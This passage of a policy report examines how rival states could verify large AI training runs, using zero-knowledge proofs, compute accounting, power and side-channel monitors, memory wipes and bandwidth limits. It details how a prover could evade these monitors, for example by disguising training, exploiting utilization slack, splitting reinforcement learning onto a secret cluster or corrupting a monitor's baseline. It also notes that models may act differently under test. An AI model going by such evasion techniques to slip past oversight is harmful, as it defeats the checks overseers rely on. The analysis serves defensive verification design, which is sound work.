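- If the run uses extra data, some batches contain text outside the committed set. When the prover trains on α times the declared data, Q random checks will find such text with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks have a 99% chance of exposing a doubling of the data, and 49 checks have the same chance of exposing a 10% increase.

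### What the projections assume

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a training run like Llama's. Most of this comes from bit-exact determinism, whose overhead they had measured only on a much smaller model. They expect hashing on the chips to add 0.5 to 1.5%, although the program they tested added 1.6 to 3.3%.

Producing the proofs costs extra. The table gives their projections for Llama on 1,024 chips, at $2 per chip-hour.

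| Part of the run to prove | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, in one direction | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

The blueprint suggests a mix of 10,000 proofs of the first kind, 500 of the second, 100 of the third and 10 of the fourth, which would cost about $326,000 in total, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. This mix offers limited protection. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten whole-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of including one of them. The smaller proofs help only if they cover the operation that the prover altered. Proving 1,000 whole steps would almost certainly expose the fraud, but would cost $14 million. Checking only that the run stayed below a computation limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, because such violations are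 easier to find.

The figures for a whole step also assume a batch of 2,048 tokens, while most of Llama's batches held 16 million. Every entry in a gradient sums contributions from all the tokens in the batch, so by the blueprint's method of counting, proving a full batch would take about 200 times as many equations. The verifier could check only a few of the texts in each batch, but then it would be less likely to notice a false one.

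The 81 terabytes cover only 100 steps, or about ten minutes of the run, because a Llama step took about six seconds on average. The verifier would have to issue a challenge within that time, or the prover would have to reconstruct older steps from saved checkpoints. The 81 terabytes also exclude the optimizer's state, which the prover needs to show that it updated the weights correctly. Complete checkpoints for 100 steps would take about 400 terabytes, which Meta's storage system could still have held easily.

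The researchers give 36 months as the time needed for a deployable proof of concept, which would mean the middle of 2029. They list 13 open problems, three of which largely determine the schedule:

- They need a faster way to compute gradients for attention with exactly repeatable results.
- They need a fixed way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the model. Nvidia's communication software changes the layout of the data with its settings, and what travels between chips is often a partial sum. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues knew of no published design that commits to a model's intermediate results as they pass through network hardware.
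- They need to prove a complete training step in the chip's own arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights. Nobody has done this yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it the riskiest part of the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

They also expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a training run the size of Llama's. A prover could try to disguise cheating as such errors, and no test yet reliably distinguishes the two.

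### Training that the blueprint does not cover

The design leaves out four common features of large training runs.

- Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. The model chooses which ones as it runs, so the prover would also have to commit to these choices and prove them.
- In reinforcement learning, the prover would have to prove how the model produced the answers it trained on. The blueprint suggests starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a simple program can score the answers. If another model did the scoring, the prover would also have to account for how it trained that model.
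- Some runs span several data centers. Different parties may control the cables between them, so the verifier might not be able to place a tap on every link.
- The taps do not see traffic inside a server, so the prover's own hashes are the only record of what the chips there exchanged.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all four as extensions that would not require a new design, but they also say frontier models increasingly depend on mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning. Until someone adds those extensions, the scheme would cover at most the first stage of training for many leading models, and none of the training for a mixture-of-experts model.

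### Proving what a finished model can do

The zkLLMPoT system, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids these problems by proving how well a finished model scores on tests. The verifier chooses the tests after the prover has committed to the weights. Because the proof doesn't cover the training run, it takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

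1. The verifier chooses what to measure, such as the model's average error in predicting a text, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The prover turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed set of equations.
3. It commits to the weights.
4. Only now does the verifier send the test texts, so the prover cannot adjust the model to them.
5. The prover runs the model on the texts. It sends the result, together with commitments to the intermediate results of every layer.
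6. Starting from the last layer, the prover uses sumchecks and table lookups to turn a claim about each layer's output into claims about its input and its weights.
7. The verifier checks that these claims connect from layer to layer, that those about the weights agree with the commitment, and that those about the input agree with the test texts.
8. It accepts the model if all the checks succeed and the result lies in the agreed range.

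Proving a test of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The verifier needed less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding separate measurements of only the main operations, rather than timing a complete proof of a real model's score. They timed the operations on artificial numbers with the same dimensions as the real models, and for the larger range of models they estimated some of the times from measured curves.

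Committing to the weights takes longer, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, but the prover does this only once per model. At that rate, committing to a model of Llama's size would take 14 to 16 hours on one chip.

Two features limit the system's use between rival states. First, the verifier must know the architecture, which many developers keep secret. Second, the proof applies to a copy of the model with whole-number weights, not to the original. The copy may behave almost exactly like the original, but the proof does not show this. A hash of the original weights also will not match the commitment to the copy, so the prover would need a separate way to show that the copy corresponds to the original.

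The choice of tests can also expose secrets. Liang and colleagues assume a verifier that follows the procedure but may try to learn more than it should. The proof hides the weights from such a verifier but reveals the test result. An unusually low error on a particular text suggests that the model saw that text in training. The researchers present this as a way to audit a model's data, but a rival could use it to find out whether a military model had trained on a certain document. The prover and verifier would have to agree in advance on the kinds of text the verifier may use.

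### Process, outcome and the claims of a treaty

Proofs of the training process and proofs of the outcome support different claims. The table compares them on the claims a rival would want checked. The first column of answers assumes the prover can feasibly prove every step, and the second assumes the blueprint works as planned.

| Claim | Every step proved | Blueprint | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|---|
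| The declared run stayed within its computation limit | yes | yes | no |
| The data included or left out certain material | yes, if a program can recognize it | only for large amounts | no, but scores may give hints |
| The developer used or avoided a certain method | yes | only in dense pre-training | no |
| The tested model is the one that the run produced and customers use | only where the weights came from | only where the weights came from | only which weights the verifier tested |
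| The cluster did no large training run | no | no | no |

A verifier can infer little from a model's score about how the model was trained. Two developers could reach the same test error with very different amounts of computation, for example because one had a better training method. A high error on a forbidden text also doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data, since a model can be trained on a text and still predict it poorly. But zkLLMPoT directly addresses rules that cap a model's score on a dangerous task, because those rules concern the model's performance.

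Proofs of claims about data have a further limit if the rule depends on human judgment, such as an expert's decision about whether a passage would help someone build a biological weapon. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for every check that relies on an outside source such as an expert or a laboratory. In their example, a company claims to have a molecule with certain properties. To confirm the claim, its partner would have to send the molecule to a laboratory, and would learn what the molecule is by doing so.

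The result does not apply to tests that are ordinary programs, such as a search for known biological sequences. Chiesa and colleagues also show a way around the result. If the expert signs each answer, the prover can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers supporting its claim. This hides the questions from the verifier but not from the expert. Rival states would therefore need an expert whom the prover trusts with its secret data and whose signature the verifier believes, and finding one is much the same problem as staffing a jointly trusted site.

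To show that customers use the model that the verifier tested, the prover would have to prove that the test results and its answers to customers came from the same committed weights. It could use a system like zkLLM to do this for a random sample of the answers. To show that the model also came from the declared run, it would need a proof of the training process that ends in those weights.

None of these methods can support a claim that a cluster was not used for any large training run, because a proof covers only the computation the prover chose to declare.

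## Detecting work that the cluster did not declare

The verifier can use compute accounting to show that a cluster did no undeclared work. This method compares the declared work with everything the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The verifier still needs other methods, such as rerunning samples of the work, to confirm that the declared jobs ran. Otherwise a prover could hide a secret run by declaring an invented job to account for its chip-hours.

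Counting the chip-hours is fairly easy. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Estimating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken is much harder.

### Balancing the hours of the Llama run

An H100's top speed is about 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. Training never reaches it, because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the top speed that a run does reach, counting only operations the model requires, is its utilization. Baker and colleagues use it to convert declared work into time:

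chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilization).

Each of Meta's chips achieved about 400 trillion operations per second, a utilization of 40%. The Llama run should therefore have taken 3.8 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40), or 26.4 million chip-hours, which matches 16,384 chips working for 67 days. If the cluster's other 8,000 chips had been busy throughout, the meters would have shown another 12.9 million chip-hours, and Meta would have had to explain them.

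A second run on the same chips is harder to notice. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% as a reasonable utilization, but the prover's engineers achieve a higher one without disclosing it. The declared run then needs less time than the verifier expects, and the prover can use the remaining time for hidden work while the total chip time still matches the verifier's estimate. The table assumes that the hidden work runs at the same utilization as the declared work.

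| Utilization actually achieved | Chip-hours left over | Hidden operations | Equivalent in GPT-3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.6 million | 9.5 × 10^23 | 3 |
| 42% | 1.3 million | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6 |
| 45% | 2.9 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 50% | 5.3 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | 30 |

An error of ten percentage points would hide a run just below the European threshold. For a declared run of 10^27 operations, an error of two points would hide 5 × 10^25 operations, more than the whole Llama run used.

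The verifier can protect itself by assuming a high utilization, but then honest provers with lower utilization fail. If it assumed 45%, Meta could account for only 23.5 million of its 26.4 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the prover reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. They acknowledge that this would be technology transfer, which rivals may not like.

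The verifier needs a model of how efficiently each kind of job should run on each kind of cluster. It could base its initial estimates on the results of similar jobs, then refine them with calculations based on the chip's design. Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, and a company that serves models may have good reasons for low utilization, such as giving customers faster answers. The verifier also has to check that the declared code contains no pointless operations, because these would inflate the work the prover can claim.

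### How much computation a power meter can rule out

A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. Meta's H100s could draw up to 700 watts each, so the run used at most about 18.5 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. That comes to about 1.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If every operation used the same amount of energy, the verifier could divide the chips' total energy use by this figure.

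*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100s and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the difference came from the number format, since short numbers take less energy to multiply than long ones. The values also mattered, and multiplying zeros took the least energy. A prover can choose both the format and the values, and the meter shows only the total energy used.

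Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on the hidden work that a meter cannot exclude. They express it as a share, β, of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format:

β = the smaller of h·(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + b and (1 − h)·γ

where

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses;
- r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules for 16-bit numbers;
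- r_cov is the lowest energy per hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules;
- b allows for uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws, and comes to about 0.26;
- γ is how many times faster the hidden work can run in a shorter number format, here 2.

The first expression is the energy the prover can save on declared work and spend on hidden work. The second is the machine time left over. The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both are about 1.16. The verifier then can't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work can use numbers with fewer bits.

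The 116% figure is an upper bound, which assumes that every uncertainty favors the prover at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of an honest run and a run that hid work worth 41% of capacity. The true worst case for these chips therefore lies between 41% and 116%.

Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own chips would lower the ceiling to 34%, because the verifier would learn how much energy that work should use. But the ceiling stays near 100% unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the prover's chips, which no method available today can establish. Assuming that the hidden work resembles real language-model computation, rather than multiplication by zeros, lowers the ceiling to 7.1%, and ruling out the power level of a cold, unused chip lowers it to 5.9%. These readings all came from the chip's own energy counter. A meter outside the chip would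 also measure the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which would widen the margin.

During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory, so they perform more operations than the model requires. Baker and colleagues would cap this extra work. Banning it would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient.

### Telling training from serving

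Sensors are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. After each batch, a training chip updates the weights, which keeps its memory busy but leaves much of its arithmetic hardware idle, so its power draw dips briefly. A chip serving a finished model doesn't update weights, so it doesn't produce this dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of it training models, serving them and doing work unrelated to AI. A classifier told the three apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained with examples of the other three. This caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth.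 Adding a test for a dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

The counters built into a chip can do a similar job without extra equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. It also misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that only served models would set off some 3,000 false alarms in each round of checks. The larger problem for a treaty is that the prover controls the software that reports the counters, so the chips would need tamper-proof counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*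 (2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving the chip timing and memory challenges.

Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 with a small model, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

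The weak point is the original recording, which the verifier has to make on the prover's hardware. If the prover secretly trains a model during that session, the monitor learns to accept training and won't flag it later. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could pass this test and still miss training that shared the chip with other work. Monitoring a commercial cluster would also require a much more varied set of recordings than one small model provides.

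A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in unison, so the building's power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center and searched its power use for this rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

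Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only large variations in the work per step defeated the search. The best version went undetected in 73% of five-minute periods, but the verifier still caught 87% of runs that used it within a day. A small test model trained this way also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

These results are simulated, and the search covered only rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. A Llama step took about six seconds, or 0.17 cycles per second, so the verifier would have to widen the search to find that run's basic rhythm. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth the measured power draw, and some data centers may want this smoothing anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the chips and the batteries.

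Sensors can also reveal more than the prover wants. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. Their own classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a verifier could use a slower probe that reveals less. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the logs on site under the prover's supervision, as the IAEA does, and that the prover be allowed to take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden functions. They also note that one sensor per chip would require making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

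### Leaving no room for other work

The verifier could make hidden training impractical instead of detecting it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines ways to do this on clusters that are only supposed to serve models.

The simplest method is to limit the traffic between server racks. Training requires chips to exchange huge gradients, while a served model receives and returns text. One post estimates from Google's published figures that a rack with the power of about 100 H100s needs roughly 20 kilobytes of incoming text per second, and it suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes per second.

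In the Llama run, 100 chips had to send about 1.2 terabytes to other servers at every step. At 100 kilobytes per second, one step would take 139 days, and a million steps would take 380,000 years. But the post cites training methods that exchange updates at least a thousand times less often, and others that compress the updates a hundredfold. If the two savings multiplied, the same run would take less than four years, and training a smaller model would take far less time.

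The verifier can also erase the servers' memory regularly, so that a hidden run loses its progress. To prevent this, the prover would have to copy the run's state elsewhere before each wipe. At the same bandwidth limit, copying a 4-terabyte Llama checkpoint off the rack would take more than a year.

To prove that it has wiped the memory, the prover can fill it with data and answer random questions about the data, as it would at a jointly trusted site. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a version in which the verifier doesn't have to send all the data.

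1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The prover's machine uses it to calculate a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer.

The processor in the test could calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond. The procedure uses only hashes that would take at least 65,536 calculations to rebuild, so a machine that answers in time must have stored them. The machines also have to be wiped at the same time, or the prover could move hidden data from one to another.

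The procedure overwrote more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer. Based on speed tests on an H200 server, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of a modern Nvidia rack would take 43 minutes, or about 24 hours including its disks. Wiping every eight hours would take up about 9% of the cluster's time if the disks were somewhere else. The wiping software also takes up some memory. Amodo Design expects to get this below one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte), which is still enough for a small model.

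A verifier can check that the text leaving a server came from the declared model by recomputing a sample of the outputs, as described in the section on network taps. According to the post, existing prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained. Combined with the traffic limit, this would leave about one kilobyte per second for hidden messages.

Finally, the verifier could require the declared work to fill the cluster. It would rerun a sample of the requests, measure how much computation or memory they need, and compare the total with what the cluster has. For computation, this is the same as compute accounting and has the same uncertainty about efficiency. Memory is easier to count because its size is fixed, and the prover can put random data in any memory the declared model doesn't use.

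### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these methods depend on training looking different from serving. It does in a run like Llama's first stage, where chips update the weights after every batch. In reinforcement learning, the chips update the weights only after the model has written many answers. Writing those answers takes a large part of the computation and is the same activity as serving customers. A power sensor meant to detect weight updates would register none on a chip that only wrote answers.

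*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that splits training between two clusters. A monitored cluster generates answers while appearing to serve customers, and a small secret cluster uses them to update the weights. The post assumes that the secret cluster has 5% of the developer's computing power. It notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden weapons were typically off by about 15%, so a rival might well miss a cluster that small.

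The two clusters would need little contact. New versions of the model have to reach the monitored servers, and the most useful answers have to come back. The post's author thinks that developers could probably manage both within the limits of current prototypes, and that training would then hardly slow down at all. At least one of three stricter measures would be needed:

- Declared work accounts for more than 95% of the cluster's computation or memory. The remainder would then add little to what the secret cluster could do by itself.
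- The verifier wipes the memory every few minutes. Sending a 3-gigabyte model to a server at 100 kilobytes per second takes about eight hours, so it would never arrive in full.
- Less than 0.01% of the output can carry hidden data. The developer could then recover only one answer in 10,000, while published experiments began to lose performance when they used one in 16.

Current methods fall short of the first two. The 5.9% ceiling that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for a power meter is just above the 5% allowed. Measuring the chip's overhead power directly, instead of estimating it, would lower the ceiling to 3%, but both figures depend on conditions that no verifier can yet meet. A wipe takes 43 minutes, so it cannot be repeated every few minutes. By the post's figures, though, a wipe every few hours would also stop a 3-gigabyte model. Shorter intervals would help only if developers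 learned to split a strong model into much smaller parts, and the author knows of no work that has done this with parts of about 5 megabytes.

The post is based on about a week of research. A more optimistic note added later says that developing such measures at short notice is feasible, and that proof of memory and recomputation are probably workable.

Checking a cluster that is allowed to train poses a different problem, because detecting training there does not show that the work was undeclared. The verifier has to work out which run a signal belongs to and how large that run is, and a power meter is poor at measuring size. Ansari doubts that rules should rely for long on the distinction between training and serving, since models increasingly gain ability from extra computation while they answer.

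### When a small hidden share is enough

A margin of error that is harmless today may become harmful as developers find training methods that need less computation to reach a given level of ability. If the amount needed halved every year, then two years from now 5% of a cluster would achieve what takes 20% of it today. Clusters are also growing, so the same percentage covers more operations each year. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors and taps outside the chip to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

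The problem would be worse if AI systems were doing much of the research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that such systems might quickly invent training methods that need very little communication. A developer might also make progress without any large run, by testing ideas on thousands of small models that each fit in one rack. Only the results of those experiments would have to leave each rack.

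One reply is that temporary measures can still be useful. The post's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around any of the three stricter measures, if AI was not yet speeding up research much. Governments could use that year to build better security features into chips. Baker and colleagues likewise expect such features to leave the smallest margins of error eventually, though using them may require replacing millions of insecure chips. They add that sensors would remain useful for longer if societies became better at withstanding misuse of AI, because causing serious harm would then take more computation.

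The parties could also accept closer inspection. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centers can often make up for missing technology, and whistleblowers or intelligence services might expose a secret project too small for meters to detect.

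## What the United States and China would have to accept

A scheme for checking training runs is useful to the United States and China only if both governments would accept its results. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, discusses how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. Its twelve authors are American, Chinese and European. They expect verification to let the two countries work together on more risks, because each would have better grounds for believing that the other was keeping its commitments.

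Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches that could complement each other. Judging by the names, zero-knowledge proofs would count as proof-based, and network taps or a jointly trusted site as infrastructure-based. Oversight presumably relies more on people and institutions, such as auditors and regulators. They also consider how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust, but they don't present a finished scheme. The methods differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both sides can accept will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry.

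Rivals have developed verification tools together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, which helped progress on arms control agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). China also lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under treaty, working alongside two Chinese bodies, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail. The essay treats this as a possible precedent for AI, but warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to uphold even national law consistently.

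### What governments and companies have said

Neither government has publicly committed to verifying anything about AI training. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

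On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of American AI developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't oblige any company to open a cluster to inspectors.

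Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for cooperation with China on safety, but they also say the United States must protect its lead. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and cooperation with China, but also for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

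Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of what it now calls super intelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Either government could use such a channel to complain about a suspicious training run, but the channel gives neither the right to examine one.

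The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The schemes for verifying training runs couldn't check compliance anyway, because a record of how a model learned doesn't show who approved a strike. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. The one restraint Bessent reported is therefore in an area where verification is unusually difficult.

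### Proof in place of promises

Some Chinese researchers have asked for verification more directly than their government has. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Dong argues that Cold War arms control did not wait for trust, because seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections meant that neither side had to rely only on the other's good intentions. Dong therefore wants researchers in China, the United States and elsewhere to build the technical tools for verification now, while trust is scarce.

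According to Dong, Beijing sees evaluations based on American companies' closed models as serving those companies, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks. Dong suspects that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy. On this view, a test that Washington designs alone would fail politically even if it were technically sound.

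Dong is too optimistic about the tools, writing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for some small computations, but nobody has yet proved a frontier training run this way. Dong acknowledges that verification is at an early stage and that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The remedy would be continuous, independent checks that both sides design together.

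Official Chinese statements support verification in general more than any particular method. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by MIRI, which favors such agreements, reports that Xi called in July 2026 for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". He did not offer to let foreigners do the monitoring. Chinese commentators have also been suspicious of American motives. Asia Times reported before the September summit that many of them thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected tighter controls to follow.

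Unofficial talks began earlier and may have made joint research easier. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds since October 2019, and each institution has published three studies of AI terms (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*). Agreed definitions matter because a treaty that limits "training" has to settle whether that includes reinforcement learning.

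### When a mismatch could be a fault

If a verifier repeats ten steps of a declared run and gets a different hash from the one the prover committed to, a chip may have made an undetected error, or the prover may have trained on something else. Provers could cheat without risk if every mismatch were excused as a chip error, but if every mismatch led to an accusation, honest provers would be accused so often that the agreement would collapse.

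The parties could agree on how many mismatches make an inspection fail. The table assumes that the verifier repeats 300 segments, that one honest segment in a thousand fails to match, and that the cheating prover has falsified 1% of its segments.

| Mismatches needed to fail | Chance an honest prover fails | Chance a cheating prover fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 96% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 64% |
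| 4 | 0.03% | 42% |

Even a 3.7% failure rate is high if inspections are monthly, because an honest prover would then have a 36% chance of failing at least one a year. Repeating more segments helps both sides. With 1,000 segments (1% of the Llama run) and a limit of five mismatches, an honest prover fails 0.4% of inspections and the cheating one fails more than 98%.

These figures depend on an accurate estimate of the normal error rate. If three in a thousand honestly reported segments failed to match, instead of one, an honest prover would fail 18% of those larger inspections. The trials of normal errors that Cankaya calls for would have to be large, because at one mismatch in a thousand, 10,000 repetitions would produce about ten mismatches, enough to estimate the rate only to within a factor of about two. The parties would also have to repeat the trials for new chips and software.

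A prover that planned to cheat would want the trials to show a high error rate, because this would give it a larger allowance. Both sides would therefore need to supervise the trials and run them on the same equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that tests of verification systems have threat models agreed beforehand, disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. Where the methods are too sensitive to publish, a panel that both sides trust could release only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

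A limit on mismatches still doesn't explain any one of them. That is the purpose of the staged disclosure that Cankaya proposes, which might work like this for a failed segment:

1. A second machine repeats the segment. If it gets the prover's result, the fault was probably in the verifier's first machine.
2. If the prover also committed to intermediate results, the two sides look for the first one that doesn't match. A faulty chip can cause an error anywhere in the calculation, while an undeclared batch changes the input from the start.
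3. The prover supplies the error logs of the chips involved and then the chips themselves, which engineers from both sides test.
4. Inspectors repeat other segments from the same days and question the staff who ran the job.
5. The two governments take up the dispute, with consequences they have agreed in advance.

None of these stages is certain to give an answer, because a skilled prover might imitate a hardware error. But the prover would have to keep its account consistent as it handed over more evidence, and a covert adversary would have to weigh the risk of an inconsistency before cheating.

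Every stage needs a deadline, because delay helps a cheater. The Llama run took 67 days, so a dispute that long could end after the prover had finished and copied the model. Daley proposes checks during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access. Repeating a training segment would take too long to help with some alarms. In September, American and Chinese security experts described a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave either government minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that they want both governments to prepare for such cases.

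The procedure also gives the verifier a reason to raise false alarms, since each one forces the prover to disclose more. The parties could limit how many disputes reach the later stages each year, but they would have to agree on the limit. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each government's number was a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

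### Who builds the devices and what inspectors learn

Engineers from both countries would have to work on monitoring equipment for advanced chips while Washington is trying to keep such chips away from China. This would be true whether the two countries built the devices together or compared the results of separate ones.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy with a license, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them as they develop their own. A treaty might need exceptions to the export rules so that each side could send the other a few chips for repeating samples of its training.

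Both countries would also need an authority that can carry out the agreement at home. Asia Society finds that in both, the people who know how to test advanced models usually don't work in the agencies with power. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary arrangements with developers, so it could not order a company to put taps on its cables. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, however, describes both delegations as generalists.

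IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. This would at least force each government to decide who speaks for it. Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims they most want checked, because some tools can support only one claim. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the answer.

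Fear of spying will shape all these decisions. An inspector checking only the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. Daley adds that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could keep the data and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected side can check what the other collected and kept. Nobody knows whether this is possible against a capable state.

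The remedies for ambiguous alarms make the problem worse because the prover may have to reveal how often its chips fail to show that a mismatch was innocent. Daley lists outage patterns among the data that could expose the reliability of a country's computing base. Meta published its 466 interruptions, but a defense ministry might prefer failing an inspection to disclosing similar data.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

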